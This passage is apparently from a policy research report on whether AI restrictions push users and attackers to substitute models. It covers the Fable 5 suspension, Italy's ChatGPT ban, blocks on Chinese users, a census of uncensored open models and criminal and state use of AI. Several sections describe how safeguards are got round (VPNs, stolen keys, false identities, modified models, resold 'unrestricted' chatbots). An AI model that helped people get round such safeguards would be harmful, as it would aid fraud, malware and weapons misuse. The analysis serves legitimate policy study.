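In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension to test whether better benchmark scores help developers finish more work, and recorded which models they turned to. The data come from GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to projects through pull requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can add a line to its work naming the model used. Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in a public pull request during the three days it was available, and followed them until 15 July.

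| Period | Share of Claude-credited pull requests that named Fable 5 | Share of all the developers' pull requests that credited Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Before release (26 May to 9 June) | Not yet released | 6.7% |
| Fable 5 available (9 to 12 June) | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| Suspension (15 to 30 June) | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| After its return (2 to 15 July) | 26.9% | 8.1% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the Claude-credited requests named Opus 4.8, so most of these developers' recorded work went to the same company's next-best model. The change took less than a day and was easy to make, since the developers kept their account and tools and only had to select a different model.

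The developers also seem to have lost little. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Yet the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). To account for changes that affected everyone, Hua compared the developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua's explanation is that the older model can already do most of the tasks people give a coding agent.

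Merge rates are a crude measure of a model's value. Developers had merged 95% of their own pull requests in a sample of 2,019, and over 90% of all the group's requests were merged in every period, so a better model could not have raised the rate much. Fable 5 might still have saved them time. But if they kept finishing their work, few of them had a pressing reason to look beyond Anthropic.

### Pull requests that didn't credit Claude

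The 74.6% figure covers only work that credits Claude, so it doesn't measure how many people left Anthropic. A developer who moved to OpenAI's Codex or to a Chinese open model would have stopped producing Claude-credited requests, and the percentage would not have changed.

Hua also collected every pull request the same developers opened, whether or not it credited Claude. The developers did not slow down, opening 4.8 a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. But about 93% of the requests opened during the suspension carried no Claude credit, and only 84 of the 253 developers active in those weeks opened any that did. Requests known to come from Opus 4.8 made up an estimated 5% of the group's total. Hua cannot tell which agent, if any, wrote the rest.

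Some of the rest was certainly Claude's work. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests whose underlying code changes named a Claude model. Only 1% also named the model in the description, and about a fifth of the descriptions didn't credit Claude at all.

The table offers some evidence against a mass departure from Claude. The share of requests that credited Claude was 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, rose to 16.5% in the release days, and fell back to 6.7% during the suspension. Developers had tried the new model heavily, and labelled it more often, for three days and then returned to their earlier level. If many had switched to another company's tools, the share should have dropped below 6.7%. The evidence is weak because a change in labelling habits could hide a modest departure.

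Fable 5's 26.9% share of Claude-credited requests after it came back understates how many people returned to it. About a third of those requests named no model, and 82% of the unnamed ones came from a single developer with a custom label. Excluding all the unnamed requests raises Fable 5's share to about 41%. The limit on subscribers' usage, the 4 July holiday, the release of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and the stricter classifier would also have lowered the share, and none of these explanations involves an open model.

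Hua's developers were also unusually likely to stay. They had adopted a new Claude model within three days and publicly credited it, so they were probably among Anthropic's most enthusiastic customers. They had not had time to build much that depended on Fable 5. A company that loses a model after building its product around it for a year faces a harder choice, though it might be more reluctant to switch to an unfamiliar supplier.

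### Displacement to a model with looser filters

Anthropic had given Fable 5 the strictest filters it had ever used, so users who fell back on Opus 4.8 moved to a model with looser ones. This is the displacement the critics predict, except that these users stayed with the same company and did not move to an open-weight model.

How much harm returned through substitute models depends on the harm ratio for finding software flaws, the task that had alarmed the government. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one attack demonstration. The substitutes were as good as Fable 5 for that task, so if nearly everyone seeking flaws switched to them, the suspension was close to its break-even point. Anthropic had an interest in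 this result, and its tests covered only the reported technique. A more powerful bypass might have given attackers capabilities that the older models lacked.

Hua's figures don't cover Mythos 5. Its customers were security teams, and if Alex Stamos was right that it was the best model for finding bugs, they had no equally good substitute while it was unavailable.

### Firms that considered open models

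Journalists who interviewed companies that summer heard more about open models. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup called Stems Labs, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise "it's almost like a drug" and was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI argued that a product becomes much less reliable if it depends entirely on one frontier model. The analyst Andrew Curran noted that GLM-5.2 was free to run on a firm's own servers just as access to the American models looked uncertain.

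These remarks express interest, but the article does not report that any of the three had moved work to an open model. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) drew on the same AFP report and put a "shift" in its headline, though it describes a change in sentiment. Dawn's only usage figures came from OpenRouter, where the shift away from the leading American companies had begun months before the order.

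The interviews and Hua's results can both be accurate. A developer who loses access to a model on Friday evening needs a replacement by Monday, and Opus 4.8 was good enough. A company that has just lost access may spend the next six months adding an open model as a backup. Hua followed the group for two weeks after Fable 5 returned, which is too short to detect that slower change.

This precautionary displacement would also differ from the kind that refusals cause, because a company that feared losing the service altogether might move requests that no filter had ever blocked. A second closed supplier protects the company against trouble at the first, but not against a government that restricts several suppliers at once. Open weights protect against both, since no government can recall a file that the company has already downloaded. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could exceed the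 immediate displacement.

There was a small test in late June of the worry about several suppliers restricting access at once. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, with the government approving each customer, while Fable 5 was still off. For five days, most customers could get neither company's newest model. But OpenAI's customers kept the models they were already using, including GPT-5.5, and the wider release came about two weeks later, so they could wait without much disruption. Nobody has published figures on what the unapproved customers did. Most of them probably carried on with GPT-5.5, because the delay did not force them to switch.

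Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned whether open models will always be available as a backup. He told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. Italians lost access from 1 April until 28 April. OpenAI offered them no older chatbot, so they could not switch to one as Fable 5's users did. But the block was based on location, so users could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

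To measure how quickly Italians looked for ways around the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared Google searches about VPNs in Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what they would have been without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52 points above the estimate on Google's 0-to-100 scale. The gap shrank over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people found a way in and stopped looking, though some may have lost interest. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and fell back once it ended.

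Searches for VPNs don't show how many people got around the block. As a more direct measure, Kreitmeir and Raschky counted users of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Ordinary use hardly changed, but use of Tor's unlisted entry points, known as bridges, rose by about 9%. Bridges hide Tor use from a user's internet provider or employer but make no difference to the website being visited, so the VPN searches are a better sign of circumvention.

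The effect on programmers' output gives an indirect measure of how many went without AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version of the Monash research, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after access was cut off. The fall was in software releases by users affiliated with an organisation, whose chance of a release on a given day had been only 2.4%. Total activity did not fall. The 2024 paper that replaced this early version covered more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

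Bonabi and colleagues estimated that the ban cut Italian users' productivity by 6.4%, based on a comparison of all 88,022 GitHub users they could place in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months. The loss was about 15% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and not statistically significant among the rest. Kreitmeir and Raschky, by contrast, found that less experienced developers were briefly more active without ChatGPT.

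Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the Monash study's four-day window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found an even larger drop of 8.7% when they limited their own data to the first week of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also recorded whether a developer did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much, and the two studies' groups of inexperienced users differed. If the loss was real, some Italians, mostly beginners, neither got around the ban nor found a full replacement.

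GitHub Copilot, a closed tool that suggests code as a programmer types and ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed legal throughout the ban. To see whether Italians switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. If many had switched, productivity should have fallen less in the supported languages. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat the two declines as similar and find no evidence of substantial switching. The gap is in the direction that switching would produce, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish it from chance, so a modest move to Copilot remains possible. Bonabi and colleagues also point out that Copilot, unlike ChatGPT, cost money.

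Kreitmeir and Raschky mention Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives that were still accessible, but neither had officially launched in the EU by then, so Italians would have needed a VPN for those as well. Open-weight models were hardly an option in April 2023. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers that February, but it was much weaker than ChatGPT and awkward to run. The ban therefore couldn't have sent many people to open models, even if they had wanted to switch.

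Italy's ban was meant to protect personal data, but it protected only the people who stopped using ChatGPT. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT were still giving their personal data to OpenAI. Circumvention would undermine a misuse filter less, because someone who reaches a filtered model through a VPN is still subject to the filter.

### Blocks on users in China

OpenAI never opened its services to mainland China, but Chinese developers used its API through proxies and foreign accounts. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would begin blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Within days, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were offering OpenAI's customers free usage and help moving their software. These companies mainly offered hosted models and kept the weights of their strongest ones private. Microsoft continued to supply OpenAI's models to eligible business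 customers in China through its Azure cloud.

A Chinese developer could therefore find a better proxy, apply to Microsoft, or accept a domestic offer. The offers show that rivals expected customers to move, but they don't show how many did. Some developers would have needed a Chinese model anyway, because Chinese rules require companies to clear a generative AI service with regulators before offering it to the public. A developer with a consumer app had probably used OpenAI's models for experiments or for products sold abroad, so it would have lost less than the headlines suggested.

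When Anthropic extended its bar to Chinese-owned firms in September 2025, Zhipu courted the affected customers, as it had after OpenAI's similar block. This time it offered GLM-4.5, whose weights anyone could download. Zhipu had also built an interface compatible with Anthropic's, so programmers could keep using Claude Code with the Chinese model. The most convenient domestic replacement was now an open-weight model, but customers who took Zhipu's offer still used it on Zhipu's servers, where the company could log what they did.

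Some users also continued to circumvent the restrictions. In late 2026, more than a year after the ownership rule, Anthropic was still closing accounts in large numbers and checking identities, which would make little sense if the barred firms had all left. The companies with the most to lose were often the best placed to keep their access, because a large corporate group can buy it through a foreign affiliate more easily than a lone programmer can.

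### Why the outcomes differed

| Episode | Way round the block | Easiest substitute | What users did, as far as the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | An older Claude model on the same account | Mostly used the older model |
| GPT-5.6 approvals, June 2026 | None for unapproved customers | GPT-5.5 | Probably stayed with GPT-5.5; unmeasured |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | VPN | Copilot, at a price | Some circumvented, some went without, few switched |
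| OpenAI in China, 2024 | Proxies | Azure or Chinese hosted models | Unknown mix |
| Claude for Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Foreign affiliates, false identities | Chinese hosted models, some with open weights | Some circumvented; the rest unknown |

In each case, the people affected seem to have chosen the option that least disrupted how they worked. That meant another model from the same company when the government removed one, and the same product through a VPN when the block depended on location. Open models became a strong candidate only when a rule shut people out of every leading American service and a local company had made switching easy.

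The length of the cut-off probably mattered too. Fable 5's users could wait out 19 days and Italians four weeks, while Chinese firms had no reason to expect a reversal. Moving to a self-run model means buying or renting hardware, testing the model and rewriting software, and that work takes months to become worthwhile. A short suspension will rarely prompt it unless people expect another.

Ordinary refusals resemble the Fable 5 suspension more than the Chinese blocks, because the user loses one capability but keeps the account. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which automates the switch those developers made. That should keep displacement low among people whose requests Opus 4.8 will answer. But someone whose request Opus 4.8 would also refuse has the same reason to leave as a firm that Anthropic has barred.

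## Which malicious users can replace a restricted service

People with harmful aims probably choose replacements much as the customers in those episodes did, but their options vary far more. A service may refuse both a teenager who is furious with a classmate and a military hacking unit, but only the unit has the staff and servers to run another model itself.

### How to describe an attacker

AI developers publish policies on the misuse they want to prevent, but they often describe the potential attackers vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the policies of twelve developers. The startup Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe any. DeepSeek and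 MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have said little publicly about potential attackers.

Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing any attacker by six attributes. One of them, infrastructure, has four levels, and the others have five each.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Does things the field thought impossible |
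| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Six months or more |

A profile combines one level from each row. A small extremist cell, for instance, might have little money or equipment but a lot of specialist knowledge and many months to work. Zhang wants to make safety tests comparable, because two developers testing for "novice misuse" may have quite different novices in mind.

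The taxonomy also helps in estimating displacement, since technical sophistication determines which substitutes a person can use. Someone at the lowest level needs a website or an app. A person must be at least at the second level to run a model on their own machine, and at least at the fourth to alter its weights. But Zhang's attributes describe what attackers can do, and the displacement rate, d, also depends on how badly they want the help and whether they know where to look for it.

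### Modified models ready to download

An attacker rarely needs the fourth level, because other people have already altered the models and shared them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counted 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, from 1,303 accounts, that held language models apparently modified to refuse less. The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. More than half of them offered a format designed for home computers, and the most common model size, about 8 billion parameters, fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

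The census tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The test counted vague answers as partial compliance, so these figures measure how often the models agreed to help, not how useful their help was.

The count is imprecise because the search selected repositories by keywords, including "roleplay", and so caught some models adapted for storytelling. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because someone may download a model again each time they rent a new machine to run it. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The census shows that these models are plentiful, but not how many of the people downloading them had harmful aims or how many had first been refused elsewhere.

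### Impulsive individuals

Someone acting in anger wants a quick answer to a fairly simple question, and an open model is usually capable of giving it. The main obstacle is impatience. Judging by the 18.8% figure, an ordinary hosted open model will probably refuse too. The person then has to learn that modified models exist, find one and set it up, and some people will have calmed down or lost interest by then.

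Nobody appears to have measured how many people in this position persist. If only a tenth do, the harm ratio, r, would have to exceed 10 for the restriction to backfire. The ratio is unlikely to be that high, though it could exceed 1 for the few who persist, because their questions don't need a strong model and nobody monitors the substitute.

Ready-made apps let malicious users replace a restricted service without installing a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored open models, reports that developers have built such models into hundreds of malicious applications, whose services include erotic role-play, child sexual abuse material and malicious code. Users of these apps may not know which model they are using. Displacement is therefore probably higher where an app already offers the forbidden service.

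### Fraudsters and spammers

Fraudsters need large amounts of cheap, fluent text, often in languages they don't speak. Small open models can already write it. Setting up a self-run model takes some effort, but a fraud operation that sends thousands of messages can justify that effort much more easily than an angry individual. If hosted services shut fraudsters out, d would probably be high and r close to 1.

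Hosted services don't shut them out, however, because a message from a fake recruiter looks much like one from a real recruiter, which gives filters little basis for blocking it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how criminals use AI, drawing on a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI had the greatest effect on activities that criminals had already largely automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. Most of the criminals who took up AI used mainstream products.

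B, the harm that a restriction initially prevents, is therefore small for fraud, so displacement can undo little. Better text also solves only one of a fraudster's problems. Hughes and colleagues describe the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has good systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams are.

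Some frauds also depend on a well-known service. In December 2025 criminals began using the sharing features of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to publish fake computer-repair instructions that installed malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Victims trusted the pages partly because they were on the AI companies' own websites. The criminals could have generated the same instructions with a model on their own computer, but that would not have given them a trusted web address.

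### Sellers of criminal AI services

Some criminals sell access to chatbots that they advertise as free of safeguards. Their customers need only the lowest level of technical skill, so these sellers could raise d for everyone else. The sellers need a model that answers forbidden requests reliably and cheaply, and they have the skill to host an open one.

Some malicious AI services use open models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that one service sold as WormGPT appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, while another with the same name appeared to run on xAI's Grok, which was closed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found forum users sharing ways to build cheap alternatives to the paid services, so a technically able customer may not need a seller.

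Other sellers only claim to be independent of the big AI companies. Xanthorox, a toolkit for producing malware and phishing campaigns, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. Customers who had paid to avoid the big AI companies were still sending requests to them, and those companies could log the requests and cut off the service.

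Buying such a service is circumvention rather than displacement, because the buyer is still using the restricted model. It is also a poor way to escape monitoring, since the buyer can't easily check what the seller is running. If developers made their commercial models useless to sellers, most sellers could probably move to open ones, so their d is high. For simple phishing and malware, r would be about 1, or higher because no AI company could shut down a service that the seller hosts.

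Demand for these services may be weaker than their advertisements suggest. Hughes and colleagues argue that claims about unrestricted chatbots teaching people to hack are overstated, because newcomers to cybercrime forums value friendship and belonging as much as knowledge. The least skilled also found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts, so for many beginners the closest substitute for a restricted model is a script that someone has already tested.

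### Skilled cybercriminals

Experienced criminals gain more. In the forum data, they mostly used AI as honest programmers do, to check for errors and write routine code. An open model can do much of this work, and r is close to 1 for it.

Several cases from 2026 go beyond routine code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first time Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Criminal groups had planned to use this one on a mass scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. The code contained signs of machine authorship, such as an invented severity score. Google doubted that the attackers had used Gemini but did not name another model, so the case doesn't show whether they used an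 open or a closed one.

Between April and June, an attacker seeking money used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November, Google reported that attackers used AI to study software updates, identify the flaws they fixed, and build attacks before users installed the updates, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. These cases are more serious than anything Hughes and colleagues found, so the forum evidence may already understate what skilled criminals do with AI.

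The harm ratio, r, depends on the task. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, said in November that attackers were mostly going after known flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. An attack on a known flaw starts from a published description or a patch, so a weaker model may be good enough. The strongest model available has an advantage in finding unknown flaws, so Kimi K3's weaker results in government testing suggest that r is below 1 for that work.

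The cost of premium models and powerful computers is another obstacle. Google's researchers call it one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reported. Open weights remove the subscription fee but not the cost of hardware. Criminals who break into a company's cloud account can use its computers instead, and the credential thief ran the campaign from inside a victim's cloud.

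Skilled criminals could therefore move to open models if they had to, and d is probably much higher for them than for impulsive individuals. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its own code, but researchers at New York University then identified it as their prototype. This widely reported case showed that malware could use an open model in this way, but not that criminals were doing so.

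### State groups

Government hacking units can meet almost every requirement in Zhang's taxonomy. They have specialists, money, their own servers and years to work, so they are the attackers most able to run or modify an open model themselves.

Many of them use American commercial models anyway. Google's February and May reports describe groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini to research targets, write code or produce propaganda. One Chinese group used it several days a week to support its break-ins, even though Gemini did not comply when the group tried to build prohibited tools. Another tested software that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. A third used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. In the autumn, Help Net Security described a Chinese group that used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write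 attack code and deceptive emails.

Some Chinese groups went to considerable trouble to keep using American services, even though they could have run capable Chinese open models without exposing their plans to an American company. This is the strongest evidence that malicious users don't easily switch to open models. These groups presumably found the American models better or more convenient, and thought the difference was worth the risk of detection.

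State groups also use open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

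If American developers excluded these groups completely, d would be close to 1, and the harm ratio would depend mainly on the capability gap and on how much Google and others now hinder these groups by monitoring their accounts. In February, Google said it had seen no state group make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, which suggests that B was modest then. The automated attacks it described in November suggest that B has grown since.

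### Why attackers stay on commercial services

A capability gap explains only some of this behaviour. PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in Google's May report, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to interpret the victim's screen and decide what to tap. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model, and open models of similar ability were available. The malware's makers probably chose it because sending a request to a commercial service is easier than running a server.

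Theft also makes commercial models cheaper. Sellers on underground markets offer access keys and shared accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to attackers with few resources, according to Sophos' *AI in the underground*. Hindustan Times describes a similar trade in unauthorised access to high-performance models. Google found one criminal server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, Help Net Security reported. A thief with a working key pays for neither the subscription nor the computing, so using a stolen commercial model can cost less than running a free open one.

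This pattern may partly reflect what AI companies can observe. Google can see what people do with Gemini, but a criminal who runs a model offline leaves no record with any AI company. Investigators may later find the malware without learning which model wrote it, as happened with the zero-day. Developers' reports would therefore show attackers using mainstream services even if many others had left. The forum study makes the finding more credible because it also found a preference for mainstream products without relying on developers' logs. But it covered the ordinary cybercrime underground, not state groups or serious organised crime.

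Attackers with stolen or disposable accounts have circumvented the restriction, so low displacement among them does not show that it works. A criminal with a working stolen key has no reason to look for an open model. If developers made identity checks and key security much stricter, B would rise, but more attackers would have a reason to move, so d would probably rise too. However, Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new kinds of AI-assisted harm, which implies that some criminals neither get round them nor find an equally good substitute.

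### Would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons

There are no known cases in which someone refused by a hosted model went on to make a biological weapon with an open one, so d has to be inferred from motives. A person planning such an attack would expect to spend months on it, so an afternoon spent installing another model would add little to the work. Among the few people who are serious, d is therefore probably high.

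It is harder to say whether the substitute would help them. Two studies published in 2026 tested how much AI helps novices. In a trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which Zhang summarises, novices answered biosecurity questions with help from several frontier models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They were about four times as accurate as novices who had only internet search.

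In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling steps in virus research, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the estimated effect of AI on a typical task ranged from moderately lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. Because so few people in either group finished the core set, the trial could not rule out a useful benefit.

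Neither trial had a group that used only open-weight models, so neither measured how well those models replace restricted ones. The knowledge trial shows how much a novice would lose by using a search engine instead of frontier models, but a blocked novice can use an open model. The laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 added little to novices' practical success. If so, refusals by those models prevented little harm from novices, whatever the novices used next. Both trials studied volunteers and tested models that are now more than a year old, and neither covered chemical weapons.

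Test scores give a rough idea of what the missing group might have shown. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same. So for written knowledge, r was probably near 1 for a novice leaving the closed models of that time. But those models could not transfer hands-on skill, which research cited by Zhang identifies as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

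Trained specialists already know most of what a novice would ask, so they gain from a model only if it can help with difficult research. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Its expert testers thought the model multiplied a researcher's efforts but produced no truly novel insights. Specialists lose more than novices by switching to a weaker model, so r for them depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones at advanced research.

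## The capability gap between frontier and open models

The capability gap is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It limits what any restriction can achieve, and it affects more than just specialists. If an open model already writes phishing emails as well as the restricted one, a refusal stops only people who won't switch. If only a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, its refusal keeps users from getting that ability until an open model has it too. In the break-even formula, c is below 1 while open models are behind on a task and reaches 1 when they catch up.

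Researchers usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model of similar ability. Results for 2026 range from about three to eight months.

### Three ways of measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag between the two dates was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

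Epoch accounted for uncertainty by re-estimating scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, a lenient rule. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both released the previous November. By estimated score alone, it was about five months behind, but the 5% rule could also count it as level with later models.

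*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only cyber skills. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice exercises to problems that need ten years' experience, and also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

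The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Its evaluation gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

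### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as putting V4 Pro level with models that were two months old. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months because its tests included some that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

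Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks but not to tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months would bring it to CAISI's eight. Epoch acknowledges that its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The LessWrong post also warns that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, which may serve a degraded version of the model. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

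AISI measured the gap on the day an open model came out, when the gap is smallest. It then grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, and Epoch's daily average includes those waiting periods. A blocked user who needs help in a particular week could face a gap several weeks longer than AISI's figure.

CAISI's eight-month gap compares American and Chinese models, not strictly closed and open ones. A single release can also change the gap. Two months after the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, in overall ability and Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. AISI had also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its own short cyber tasks, so the two institutes agree closely when they test the same model on the same subject.

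### Figures from the autumn

In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber work, was six to seven months behind the frontier. That is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the methods differ, so it isn't good evidence that the gap had widened.

Some observers expected the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that it could grow to nine months, from between three and six. The reasons were that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that American developers had become better at preventing distillation.

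The most recent figure points the other way. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Those lags go back to 1 September and 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the score of Fable 5.1 and Ergo that of Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general scores, so open models could still lag further on cyber tasks. The result also doesn't refute the forecast in Tom's Hardware, because a chip shortage would mostly affect models that Chinese companies have yet to train.

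None of these estimates covers help with biological weapons. AISI explicitly warns against applying its cyber figures to other capabilities.

### Dangerous tasks with a threshold

The average gap between frontier and open models can be misleading about a specific danger. Many attacks either work or fail, so a model that completes most of the steps may be no use to an attacker. The tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI in July illustrate this. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model receives 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the patch for each, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't. The most serious step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

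| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | About 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, completed | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's overall score was more than two fifths of the leaders', but in the test it showed no detectable ability to take control of a machine.

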